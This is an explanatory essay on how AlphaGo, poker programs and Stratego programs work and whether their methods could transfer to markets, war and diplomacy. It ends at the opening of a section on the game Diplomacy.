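# From Go to Finance and Geopolitics: Can Game-Playing AI Methods Transfer to Real-World Strategy?

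## The claim, how AlphaGo works, and what would count as a fundamental limit

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014, built AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professional players, four games to one in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), specialists in computer games had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Two later versions, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, were trained without human games, and AlphaZero also mastered chess and its Japanese relative, shogi.

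These programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward that measures how well things went, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In Go, the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo got much of its practice from self-play, which means playing many games against copies of itself, and its successors got all of theirs that way.

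People have long compared Go to war, which led some to ask whether a method that mastered Go could also master war, markets or diplomacy. Some think it could in principle, and that only the implementation remains. Others think hidden information, open-ended options and a shortage of data impose limits that engineering cannot remove.

### The claim and its early critics

The physicist Max Tegmark made the boldest version of the claim in *Life 3.0* (2017). He argued that because Go is one of the ultimate strategy games, AI was ready to challenge or help the best human strategists in investment, politics and war. He granted that such problems involve human psychology, missing information and chance, but wrote that poker programs had already shown that "none of these challenges are insurmountable".

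That year, the poker program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it at Carnegie Mellon University, listed finance, negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications among the many real situations with hidden information, and described their techniques as "not specific to poker". Sandholm had a financial interest in that view. According to Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, a company he founded to apply strategic reasoning technology holds an exclusive licence. Frank Pfenning, the head of their department, went further in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, where he saw implications for any realm "in which information is incomplete and opponents sow misinformation", including military strategy.

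Pfenning uses "incomplete" for two situations that game theorists distinguish. Information is imperfect when the players know the rules but some facts are hidden. In poker, for example, everyone knows the deck, the order of betting and the payouts, but some of the cards are hidden. Information is incomplete when the players do not know the game itself, as when a general is unsure what the enemy wants or is able to do. A victory at poker is evidence about imperfect information, and applying it to war takes a further argument that the announcement did not supply.

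Sandholm made a more careful claim in remarks printed by Communications of the ACM, saying that the methods suit "any multi-agent setting that can be formalized". Formalising a setting means writing down who the players are, what each can do and see, and what each outcome is worth to them. Anyone who could do that for a currency crisis would arguably have finished the hardest part before training began.

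Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, makes a different case. He told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are useful because each is "a microcosm of something important in real life" that one can practise many times. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes AlphaGo as the signal that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. That claim is about science, where the thing under study does not bluff or change its behaviour because somebody has understood it. Even if it is right, it does not prove the claim about markets and war.

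In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by three games to none. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy responded with a blog post, "AlphaGo, in context", arguing that few problems outside games have the features that make Go convenient for AI. Go involves no chance, and both players see everything. The moves are discrete, a perfect simulator is available, games are fairly short, the result is clear and quick to compute, and there are huge collections of human games to learn from. The last feature turned out to be unnecessary within months, when AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.

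Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to DeepMind's description of its programs as starting from a blank slate, because the programmers had built in the rules, the structure of the board and the whole apparatus of tree search. In his judgement, the results supported the claim that this built-in machinery may suffice for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games". He contrasted these with the stock market, the fog of war and the board game Diplomacy, where players must form coalitions, and he expected each kind of task to need its own built-in machinery. This was a sound reading of the evidence in January 2018. Marcus noted that the broader conjecture had not had a published test, and he did not argue that transfer is impossible.

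A month later, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gathered similar doubts from researchers. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," said Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, observed that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Noam Brown, who helped create Libratus, complained that most of the field had neglected hidden information. He was confident that his own methods would transfer to the real world, but sure that AlphaGo's would not transfer by themselves. To judge who was right, we need to know what AlphaGo does at each step.

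### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as a set of fairly standard parts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) and attributes the technical difficulty of Go to scale alone. A game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. With unlimited time, a program could find the best move in every position by working backwards from every finished game, assuming that each side always chooses the continuation that is best for itself. No computer can do this for Go, so AlphaGo examines only a tiny part of the tree of continuations. It uses two neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable weights, to choose which part to examine and to evaluate the positions in it.

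One network, the policy, takes a position and returns a probability for every move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million of their moves from an online server. Playing from these probabilities without looking ahead, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. DeepMind's engineers later used the same network to estimate that a human would have played AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of the second game against Lee, about one time in 10,000.

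The policy then improved by trial and error, playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, an old and simple training method called REINFORCE made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. If the game ended with result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), each move a that the policy had made in position s shifted its weights in the direction z · ∇ log p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the probability the policy gave that move. This is crude, because a brilliant move in a lost game gets the same z as the blunder that lost it, but the errors average out over very many games. After more than a million games, the policy won 85% of its games against Pachi.

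The other network is the value function, which estimates the final result from a given position. Ideally it would give the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but nobody has data on that. DeepMind used a substitute: the chance that the improved policy would win from there when playing against itself. The policy played another 30 million games, and the value network learned to predict each result from a single position out of that game. (Neighbouring positions in one game are so alike that a network trained on all of them tends to memorise games.)

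Search ties the two networks together. Chess programs since the 1950s had tried all moves to some depth, Plaat explains, because a deep attack may lurk behind a harmless-looking move. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, samples continuations and deliberately leaves moves out, and in Go it worked much better. In AlphaGo each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree examined so far. At every position s along the way it follows the move a with the highest value of

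Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried a, P(s,a) is the probability the policy assigns to a, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves with a high probability under the policy and few simulations so far, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

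An invented example has three plausible moves, 100 simulations so far, c = 1, and values from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The bonus for move B is 0.40 × √100 / 32 = 0.125.

| Move | Policy probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.282 |
| B | 0.40 | 31 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.295 |
| C | 0.10 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.150 |

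Move A has the best average, but B gets the next simulation because it has had fewer visits than its probability warrants. The simulation continues below B until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search adds this position, the policy supplies probabilities for its moves, and the value function scores it. (The original AlphaGo blended that score with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game by a simpler, faster policy.) Suppose the score is −0.47 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The search passes it back up the path, which lowers B's average from 0.17 to 0.15 and its sum to 0.272. Move A now has the highest sum, so it gets the next simulation. When the time for the move runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

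AlphaGo Zero moved this search inside the training. It began with random weights and a single network that gives both a policy p and a value v. The program played itself, with a full search at every move, and stored for each position the share of visits π(a) that each move had received and, once the game was over, the result z. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

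plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The sum pulls the policy towards the search's verdict. In the example, the policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%; after the extra simulation the visits stand at 60, 32 and 9, or 59%, 32% and 9%, and the network learns to lean that way before any search. A better network makes the next search better, which gives better targets for the next round of training.

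This loop gives the network much more precise feedback than REINFORCE does. In a game of 150 moves, the search provides feedback on each move instead of leaving the network with only the final result. As the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode explains, simple trial-and-error training of a language model has to work out which of 100,000 or more words and word fragments led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search proposes a better action at every move. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi, with only the rules changed.

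### What Go supplies

The recipe draws on six things that Go provides at no charge.

1. Known rules. To look ahead, the search needs the exact position that follows each move it tries, and the rules give it. An approximate model is a good deal worse than it sounds, since errors pile up along a line of play: if a model predicts the next position correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a line of 20 moves wholly right only about two times in three. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a true model and a learned estimate differ hugely when reality is complex. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) did learn a usable model of its own for board games and Atari video games, which answers part of Marcus's complaint about built-in rules.

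2. Full visibility. Each simulation starts from the current position, and a player who cannot see the other's cards has no single current position to start from. The selection formula is in trouble as well. It compares one average value per move, whereas in poker, as Brown and Sandholm point out, the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it: a bluff pays only for someone who does not bluff all the time.

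3. Two players with opposed interests. When the search passes a score back up the tree, one number serves both sides, because +0.3 for Black is −0.3 for White. Self-play depends on the opposition too. A copy that is trying to win is always an even match, and it punishes each new weakness at once. Theory adds a guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by changing only their own) can expect at least the value of the game against anybody, however strangely they play. With three players, or with two who could both gain, the guarantee lapses, and habits that work among copies may fail among strangers.

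4. A fixed list of moves. The policy network has one output for each of 362 actions, the 361 points of the board and a pass. A long list is manageable. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes a version of MuZero that considered only 50 sampled moves in each position and played nearly as well as one that could consider them all. Sampling still needs something to sample from, however, and a negotiator who thinks up a new clause has stepped outside any list.

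5. A clear score. Both of the program's training targets lead back to z, the result of the game. Without an agreed z the value function has nothing to predict, and with a badly chosen one the program gets good at the wrong thing. Domingos's example in Quanta Magazine is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016 whose goal was to engage people. Racist insults turned out to engage them best, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

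6. A free simulator. The self-play loop needs games by the million. At one game an hour, day and night, the 30 million games behind AlphaGo's value function would take a human player about 3,400 years. Mistakes in these games cost nothing except electricity, so the program can afford to make nearly all of them.

A simulator can differ from the environment it represents, which is easy to overlook in Go because the rules and the simulator are practically the same code. A driving simulator can run cheaply all night and still leave out the bird that flies straight at the camera. Some items in Karpathy's list, such as chance, matter less than they seem to. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s learned from self-play and reached the level of human experts despite the dice, because the odds of a die are part of the rules.

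Sandholm's condition is that someone has formalised the setting, so it has known rules, a list of actions and a score, and a computer can simulate it. Libratus showed that a program can play well in such a setting even when some information is hidden. For a market or a war, the argument is largely about whether the setting can be formalised in this way.

### Three kinds of obstacle

A problem that lacks one of the six may still be within reach. An obstacle is an implementation barrier if more engineering, computing power or obtainable data would remove it. It is a limit of the method if it stops AlphaGo-style training but another approach can overcome it. It is a fundamental limit if no method can overcome it, because the necessary information does not exist, the goal is undefined, or rivals cancel out the gain.

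The first test for telling them apart is whether the same method would reach the required level with a thousand times the computing power and every record that anyone could actually collect. If it would, the obstacle is an implementation barrier. The best evidence for that is a performance curve that is still rising, or a later system that reached the required level. If the curve would flatten too soon, the next question is whether anyone or anything, including human experts, does the task well by another route. A single success would show that the limit lies in the method. Only if every route fails does a fundamental limit become a serious possibility, and failure alone does not establish it, since in 2015 every route to superhuman Go had failed too. Anyone who claims a fundamental limit should be able to explain its cause by identifying which fact nobody could have known, which goal nobody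 can state, or which rival will respond and how.

The video game StarCraft II shows why the question of scale should come first. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine described it as a game that AI still could not beat, and attributed this to the thousands of moves in a game and the speed at which players must make them. Both are matters of scale. Plaat already counts StarCraft among the breakthroughs of self-play. The winning design differed from AlphaGo's, so engineering alone does not explain the success, but the difficulty was not a fundamental limit.

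Limits of the method can appear even on small boards. Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and lose if they eat the poisoned corner. Exact calculation gives the perfect move in both games, and AlphaZero played them strongly but not perfectly. To win at Chomp, a player must leave the opponent in a losing position after every turn, and the program did not do this consistently. When the researchers added training targets from the exact solution, it played flawless full games on a 10 by 11 board and nearly flawless ones on a 9 by 10 board, and it improved at Connect Four without becoming perfect. Since another method could find the right answers, the fault lay with learning from wins and losses alone. But like most cases, this one may not fit neatly into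 one category, because much longer training might have narrowed the gap, which would make implementation part of the obstacle.

A fundamental limit applies to people as well as machines, which both sides of the debate tend to forget. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, no forecaster can call more than 60% of the tosses correctly in the long run, because nobody knows in advance what would determine the next toss. But someone who tries to match the pattern by calling heads on 60% of tosses and tails on 40% will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A machine that always calls heads will do eight percentage points better without exceeding the limit. So a proof that crises or prices are partly unpredictable would not show that people will go on handling them better than machines, and machines could outperform people while the limit remained.

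Go itself has room of this kind. The game designer Lantz, in *Go Lives*, suggests that perfect play may be beyond any physically possible computation. Strictly speaking, this is an implementation barrier, though one that nobody will ever overcome, because the rules fix the answer and the goal is plain. In practice it limits everyone, and the program KataGo plays much closer to perfectly than any human does. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and with KataGo's special settings for handicap games apparently switched off. Even the best human is normally expected to lose with that head start, and the Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed, found the result astonishing.

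When rivals cause the limit, the gains available within it can also shrink. A trader with a better forecasting program profits for as long as competitors lack one. Once they have one too, their orders move the price before the trader's do, so the program earns nothing even though it forecasts as well as before.

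## Poker and Stratego: playing when information is hidden

Two-player poker and Stratego, like Go, have known rules, opposed interests, a list of legal moves and a clear score, and they are easy to simulate. But both hide information. In poker, neither player can see the other's cards. Stratego, a board wargame in which each side arranges its pieces in secret, hides far more. If AlphaGo's method fails in these games, hidden information is almost certainly the reason.

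### Why looking ahead fails

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) show the difficulty with a game small enough to work out by hand. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise, the other player guesses how it landed. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The other player loses whatever the owner gains, and vice versa.

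If the guesser says heads with probability q, the owner earns an average of 1 − 2q dollars by playing a heads coin and 2q − 1 dollars by playing a tails coin. The owner plays or sells each coin, whichever earns more. If the guesser always says tails, the owner plays heads for $1 and sells tails for −$0.50, averaging $0.25. If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells heads for $0.50 and plays tails for $1, averaging $0.75. If the guesser says heads 25% of the time, playing either coin earns the same as selling it, and the owner averages zero. The guesser cannot do better, because the owner can average zero by always selling.

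Now swap the two sale prices, so that tails sells for $0.50 and selling heads costs $0.50.

| Probability of guessing heads | Owner's average, original prices | Owner's average, swapped prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| 25% | $0 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $0 |
| 100% | $0.75 | $0.25 |

By the time the guesser chooses, the chance to sell has gone. The guesses and their payoffs are the same in both versions, yet the best probability of saying heads rises from 25% to 75%. AlphaZero's search starts at the current position and examines only what can follow from it, so the sale prices would not affect its choice.

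An obvious fix is to estimate how likely each side of the coin is, given that the owner did not sell. Brown and Sandholm try this with an owner who is expected to play three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. A coin in play is then heads 60% of the time, and the best reply to that estimate is to say heads every time. Even if the estimate is correct for the owner's past behaviour, this reply gives the owner a reason to change. An owner who notices it will sell every heads coin, play every tails coin and collect an average of $0.75.

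Rock-paper-scissors shows a related fault, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Suppose a program chooses first and keeps its choice secret. It looks one step ahead and assumes, as a chess program would, that the opponent will reply with equilibrium play, which here means choosing each option a third of the time. Against that reply, rock, paper and scissors all have an expected value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. But an opponent who notices will then play paper every time, so the expected values are zero only if the program keeps mixing its choices.

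### Learning from regret

The coin guesser can still play safely by saying heads 25% of the time. The owner then averages zero with any strategy, and the guesser does not need to know how the owner thinks. Playing a Nash equilibrium strategy protects a player in this way in every two-player zero-sum game.

A strategy with this protection may not profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against somebody who plays rock every time. In poker, there are many ways to make a mistake, and mistakes lose money against an equilibrium player even if that player isn't looking for them.

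Programs find such strategies through self-play, with a training rule suited to hidden information. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the rule with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. A player who chooses rock against paper loses $1. Paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, and scissors would have won, which is $2 better, so the player's regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the accumulated regrets, so rock gets 0, paper 1/3 and scissors 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock, that round adds regrets of 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

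These probabilities keep swinging, and an opponent who knew the rule could exploit each swing. But the average of all the strategies used in training settles down. To see why, suppose two copies play many rounds and copy A wins an average of v per round from copy B. If A's average regret is below a small number ε, no fixed strategy would have earned A more than v + ε against B's average play. If B's average regret is also below ε, no fixed strategy for B would have held A's average play below v − ε. So neither copy can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy, and as ε shrinks, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium. The argument relies on A's gain being B's loss, and it does not carry over to three players.

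At each decision in a hand of poker, the player cannot tell apart the situations that differ only in the opponent's cards. These situations form an information set, and the player must choose each action with the same probability in all of them. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). The method runs regret matching separately at every information set. During self-play the program can see both hands, so it can compute what each untried action would have earned. It weights the regret by the probability that the cards dealt and the opponent's actions would lead to that point if the player tried to reach it.

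Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. A program can therefore work on each decision separately and still approach an equilibrium of the whole game. In the coin game, such training would take the sale prices into account, because every round of training starts from the toss. In 2007 the method nearly solved a simplified poker game with 1.65 trillion states in less than 14 days on four processors.

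### Libratus and Pluribus

Full-size poker is much larger. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers have essentially solved it with a variant of the same algorithm. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹, too many to visit even once.

Libratus began by solving a smaller version of the game that treats similar bets and similar hands as identical (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2018). For the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. The solution gave Libratus a rough plan for the whole game, called a blueprint, which it followed only in the early betting rounds.

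From the third round onwards, it computed a more detailed strategy for its current situation. To avoid the coin guesser's mistake, it let an imaginary opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. A strategy that did well on average but let opponents earn more with certain hands than before would fail this test, because opponents holding those hands would play on.

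In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against the four professionals over 20 days. It won $1,766,250 in chips, or nearly $15 a hand. That is 0.147 of a big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Each evening the professionals worked together to find weaknesses in the program. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a supercomputer spent each night repairing the three most important ones they had found. Libratus did not try to exploit the professionals' habits, because a program that departs from equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable itself.

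Two years later, Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six players with Pluribus. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimated would cost about $144 to rent. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Pluribus won over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who played five at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, so the evidence that it beats professionals is weaker than it was for Libratus. However, Pluribus also won when professionals each played alone against five copies of it.

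With six players, the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a game where everyone picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed only to beat good players, which their program did in a game whose rules forbid players to team up.

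### Searching over beliefs

Libratus and Pluribus trained first and searched later, whereas AlphaZero owed much of its strength to searching during training. Doing the same in poker required a new definition of a position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains this definition with an invented card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards in private and can fold, call or raise.

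Now suppose the players cannot see even their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability that they would take each action with each possible card. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for it. Everyone can then update their estimate of which card the player holds. If a player announces that they would always raise with an ace and one time in four with anything else, a raise lifts the probability that they hold an ace from 1 in 13 to 1 in 4.

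The two versions are strategically the same game, but in the one with the referee, both players have the same information. A position in that version consists of the public actions so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, every such position has a single correct value, so a value function can learn it and a search can rely on it.

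DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta, already used values of this kind. It beat professional players shortly before Libratus's match (*DeepStack*, 2017), although Spice notes that it had not faced the very best. Its value function learned from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by putting stones on the board at random.

Their own program, ReBeL, learned its values from self-play, with a search at every step. In a game with no hidden information, it reduces to something close to AlphaZero. ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, and won by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.069. When its designers tried training the value function on random situations in a smaller version of the game, the function learned nothing useful.

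In two-player poker, hidden information limited AlphaGo's method in a fairly narrow way. Self-play, value functions and search still worked, but positions had to include beliefs about the hidden cards, and the search had to aim at an equilibrium. Those beliefs are a list of probabilities, one for each hand a player might hold, so the list grows with the number of possibilities. In Texas hold'em a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, which a computer can list easily. In Stratego a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, too many to list.

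### Stratego

Each Stratego player sets up 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10 by 10 board, with only their blank backs facing the enemy. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces and the lower-ranked one is usually removed, so even the winner gives away information. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. Because ranks stay hidden until a battle, a player can bluff for a long time by advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

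DeepMind's DeepNash, the subject of *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned to set up and move its pieces entirely by self-play, without search. When information is hidden, ordinary self-play can go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to whatever beats the current favourite move. DeepNash's training counters this by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Learning then settles on a policy that becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The paper reports that DeepNash reached the level of human experts, and says the search methods used in poker "are not applicable to such an elaborate game".

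DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that this record overstates its strength, because most strong players had already left the site and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The criticism comes from the builders of a rival program, who could not settle the matter with a match because DeepMind told them DeepNash's code no longer works. Still, the 2023 losses make it hard to claim that DeepNash had overtaken the best humans.

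A team from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built the rival program, Ataraxos. It trains one network to set up the pieces and another to move them, and both learn from the results of the same self-play games. As in DeepNash, a penalty discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. The penalty and the size of each update both start large and shrink during training, and keeping them in proportion prevents the circling. If the penalty fades too fast, the policy improves quickly at first, then turns predictable and stops learning, while if it fades too slowly, play remains weak.

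A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from self-play games, where the correct answers are recorded. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its previous predictions into account, so that the complete guess is consistent. Ataraxos can then sample likely arrangements instead of listing all 10³³, much as AlphaGo's search samples a few continuations when there are too many to search in full.

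Before each move, the program fills in the hidden pieces with such guesses. It tries candidate moves on the resulting boards, continues each line for up to 40 moves with its own policy playing both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then raises the probabilities of the moves with good averages, lowers the others, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities, whereas AlphaGo would have played the highest-ranked move. In the match described below, the program ran 1,000 of these continuations per move, which took about 1.26 seconds.

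Sokota and colleagues switched off parts of the search and measured the effect in Elo, a rating system in which stronger players have higher ratings. They found that the adjustment has to be modest.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume a randomly playing enemy | 2,148 |
| Search free to depart from the trained policy | 1,733 |

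A search with no tie to the trained policy was much worse than no search at all. According to the team, the search learned to exploit quirks of the program's own network, which played both sides in the simulated continuations, and other opponents do not share those quirks. Without the learned guesses about hidden pieces, the program would lose most of the benefit of searching but would still be stronger than its policy alone.

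In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship and lost the other two.

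| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Results at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The improvement came mainly from better algorithms, with some help from a fast simulator that the team wrote for graphics processors. Scale was not the main factor, since DeepNash used several hundred times as much computation and did not reach the top. The claim that search could not work in Stratego was disproved after about three years.

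The same design also beat top players at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, and it beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. The design can therefore handle hidden information in some games that are not two-player and zero-sum. In Hanabi, however, the program played with copies of itself, which is easier than cooperating with strangers.

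### When the game itself is unknown

Sokota and colleagues write that financial markets, military conflict and negotiations all involve imperfect information. An MIT News article, *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*, reports the hope that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions. Some of the researchers behind the poker programs are already pursuing similar applications commercially, at the trading firm EquiLibre and at Sandholm's military company, Strategy Robot. The conclusion of the Ataraxos paper is more careful, promising practical AI for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

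A simulator of a conflict has to contain the players' aims and options, but in a real conflict these may be hidden. This is incomplete information, which the literature often doesn't distinguish clearly from imperfect information. The title of Zinkevich and colleagues' paper refers to incomplete information, but the game the paper formally defines is one of imperfect information.

In a series of papers in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to turn an unknown game into a larger, known game with hidden facts. He used the term "type" for everything a player privately knows about their own aims, abilities and beliefs. He then imagined that the game begins with a lottery, which draws a type for each player from a list with known probabilities and shows each player only their own. After that, everybody knows the rules, including the odds in the lottery, but not what the others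 drew. Regret minimization applies to this larger game as it does to poker.

In poker, the lottery that assigns each player a type actually takes place when the cards are dealt. A player's type is their two-card hand, there are 1,326 possible hands, and the deck fixes the odds of each. No one can reasonably dispute, for example, that 6 of the 1,326 are pairs of aces.

In a hypothetical border dispute, one state is deciding whether to press a demand on another, which may be resolute and fight or irresolute and give way. For the first state, success is worth 1, war is worth −3, and keeping quiet is worth 0. If p is the probability that the second state is resolute, pressing the demand is worth (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p. The first state should therefore press if p is below 25% and keep quiet if it is above. The demand is worth +0.2 when p is 20% and −0.2 when p is 30%. A program could solve this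 game instantly for any given p, but it could not calculate p from the known contents of a deck, as it can calculate the odds of a hand in poker.

The two states would also have to agree on p, and each would have to know that the other agreed. Suppose the first state puts it at 20%, while the second assumes that the first puts it at 40%. The second state expects no demand and is unprepared when one arrives. An equilibrium computed for either number would match only one state's beliefs. Brown and colleagues make the still stronger assumption, for ReBeL's training, that all players know the rules and each other's strategies. They mention the argument that an opponent who plays often enough would eventually work out a program's strategy. This argument is reasonable for 120,000 hands of poker but has little force in a crisis that happens once.

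The list of types may cause more trouble than the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each type by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the second state's leader wants a war for domestic reasons, and nobody put such a leader on the list, the program will treat every provocation as the act of a resolute or an irresolute state. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that one can always construct a set of types rich enough to include everything players might believe about each other's beliefs. But their construction requires someone to first list the basic facts that the players may be uncertain about.

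How serious this is depends on the records available. A company that runs online advertising auctions sees the same bidders return millions of times and can estimate how much different kinds of bidder are willing to pay, so incomplete information is mostly an implementation barrier. A government that faces a new leader in a new dispute has only a handful of loosely similar cases, and more computing power would not add to them. Its human advisers don't know p either, although they may have evidence about the leader that isn't in any dataset.

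A program can do without the probabilities by choosing the strategy whose result is best when the odds are as unfavourable as they could be, much as an equilibrium strategy in poker protects against the most dangerous opponent. In the border dispute, the worst case is a rival that is certain to be resolute, so the program would never press a demand. A rival that discovered this could take whatever it liked. A war would also harm both states, so the dispute is not a zero-sum game, and the guarantee that let Libratus ignore its opponents' psychology would not hold even if everyone agreed on the types and the odds.

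## Diplomacy: several players, alliances and free conversation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a great power in 1901 Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Capturing supply centres lets a player build more armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins. There are no dice and no hidden pieces. On each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, then write down orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time.

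All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), nobody can win without help, so players have to form alliances. But the rules don't require players to keep their agreements, and only one player can win.

In two-player poker, neither player has a reason to cooperate. The seven players' scores in Diplomacy also add up to a fixed total, but France and Germany can both gain by dividing England's supply centres between them. To do this, they have to use ordinary language to agree on exact orders, and each has to judge whether the other is sincere.

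### Which side of the road?

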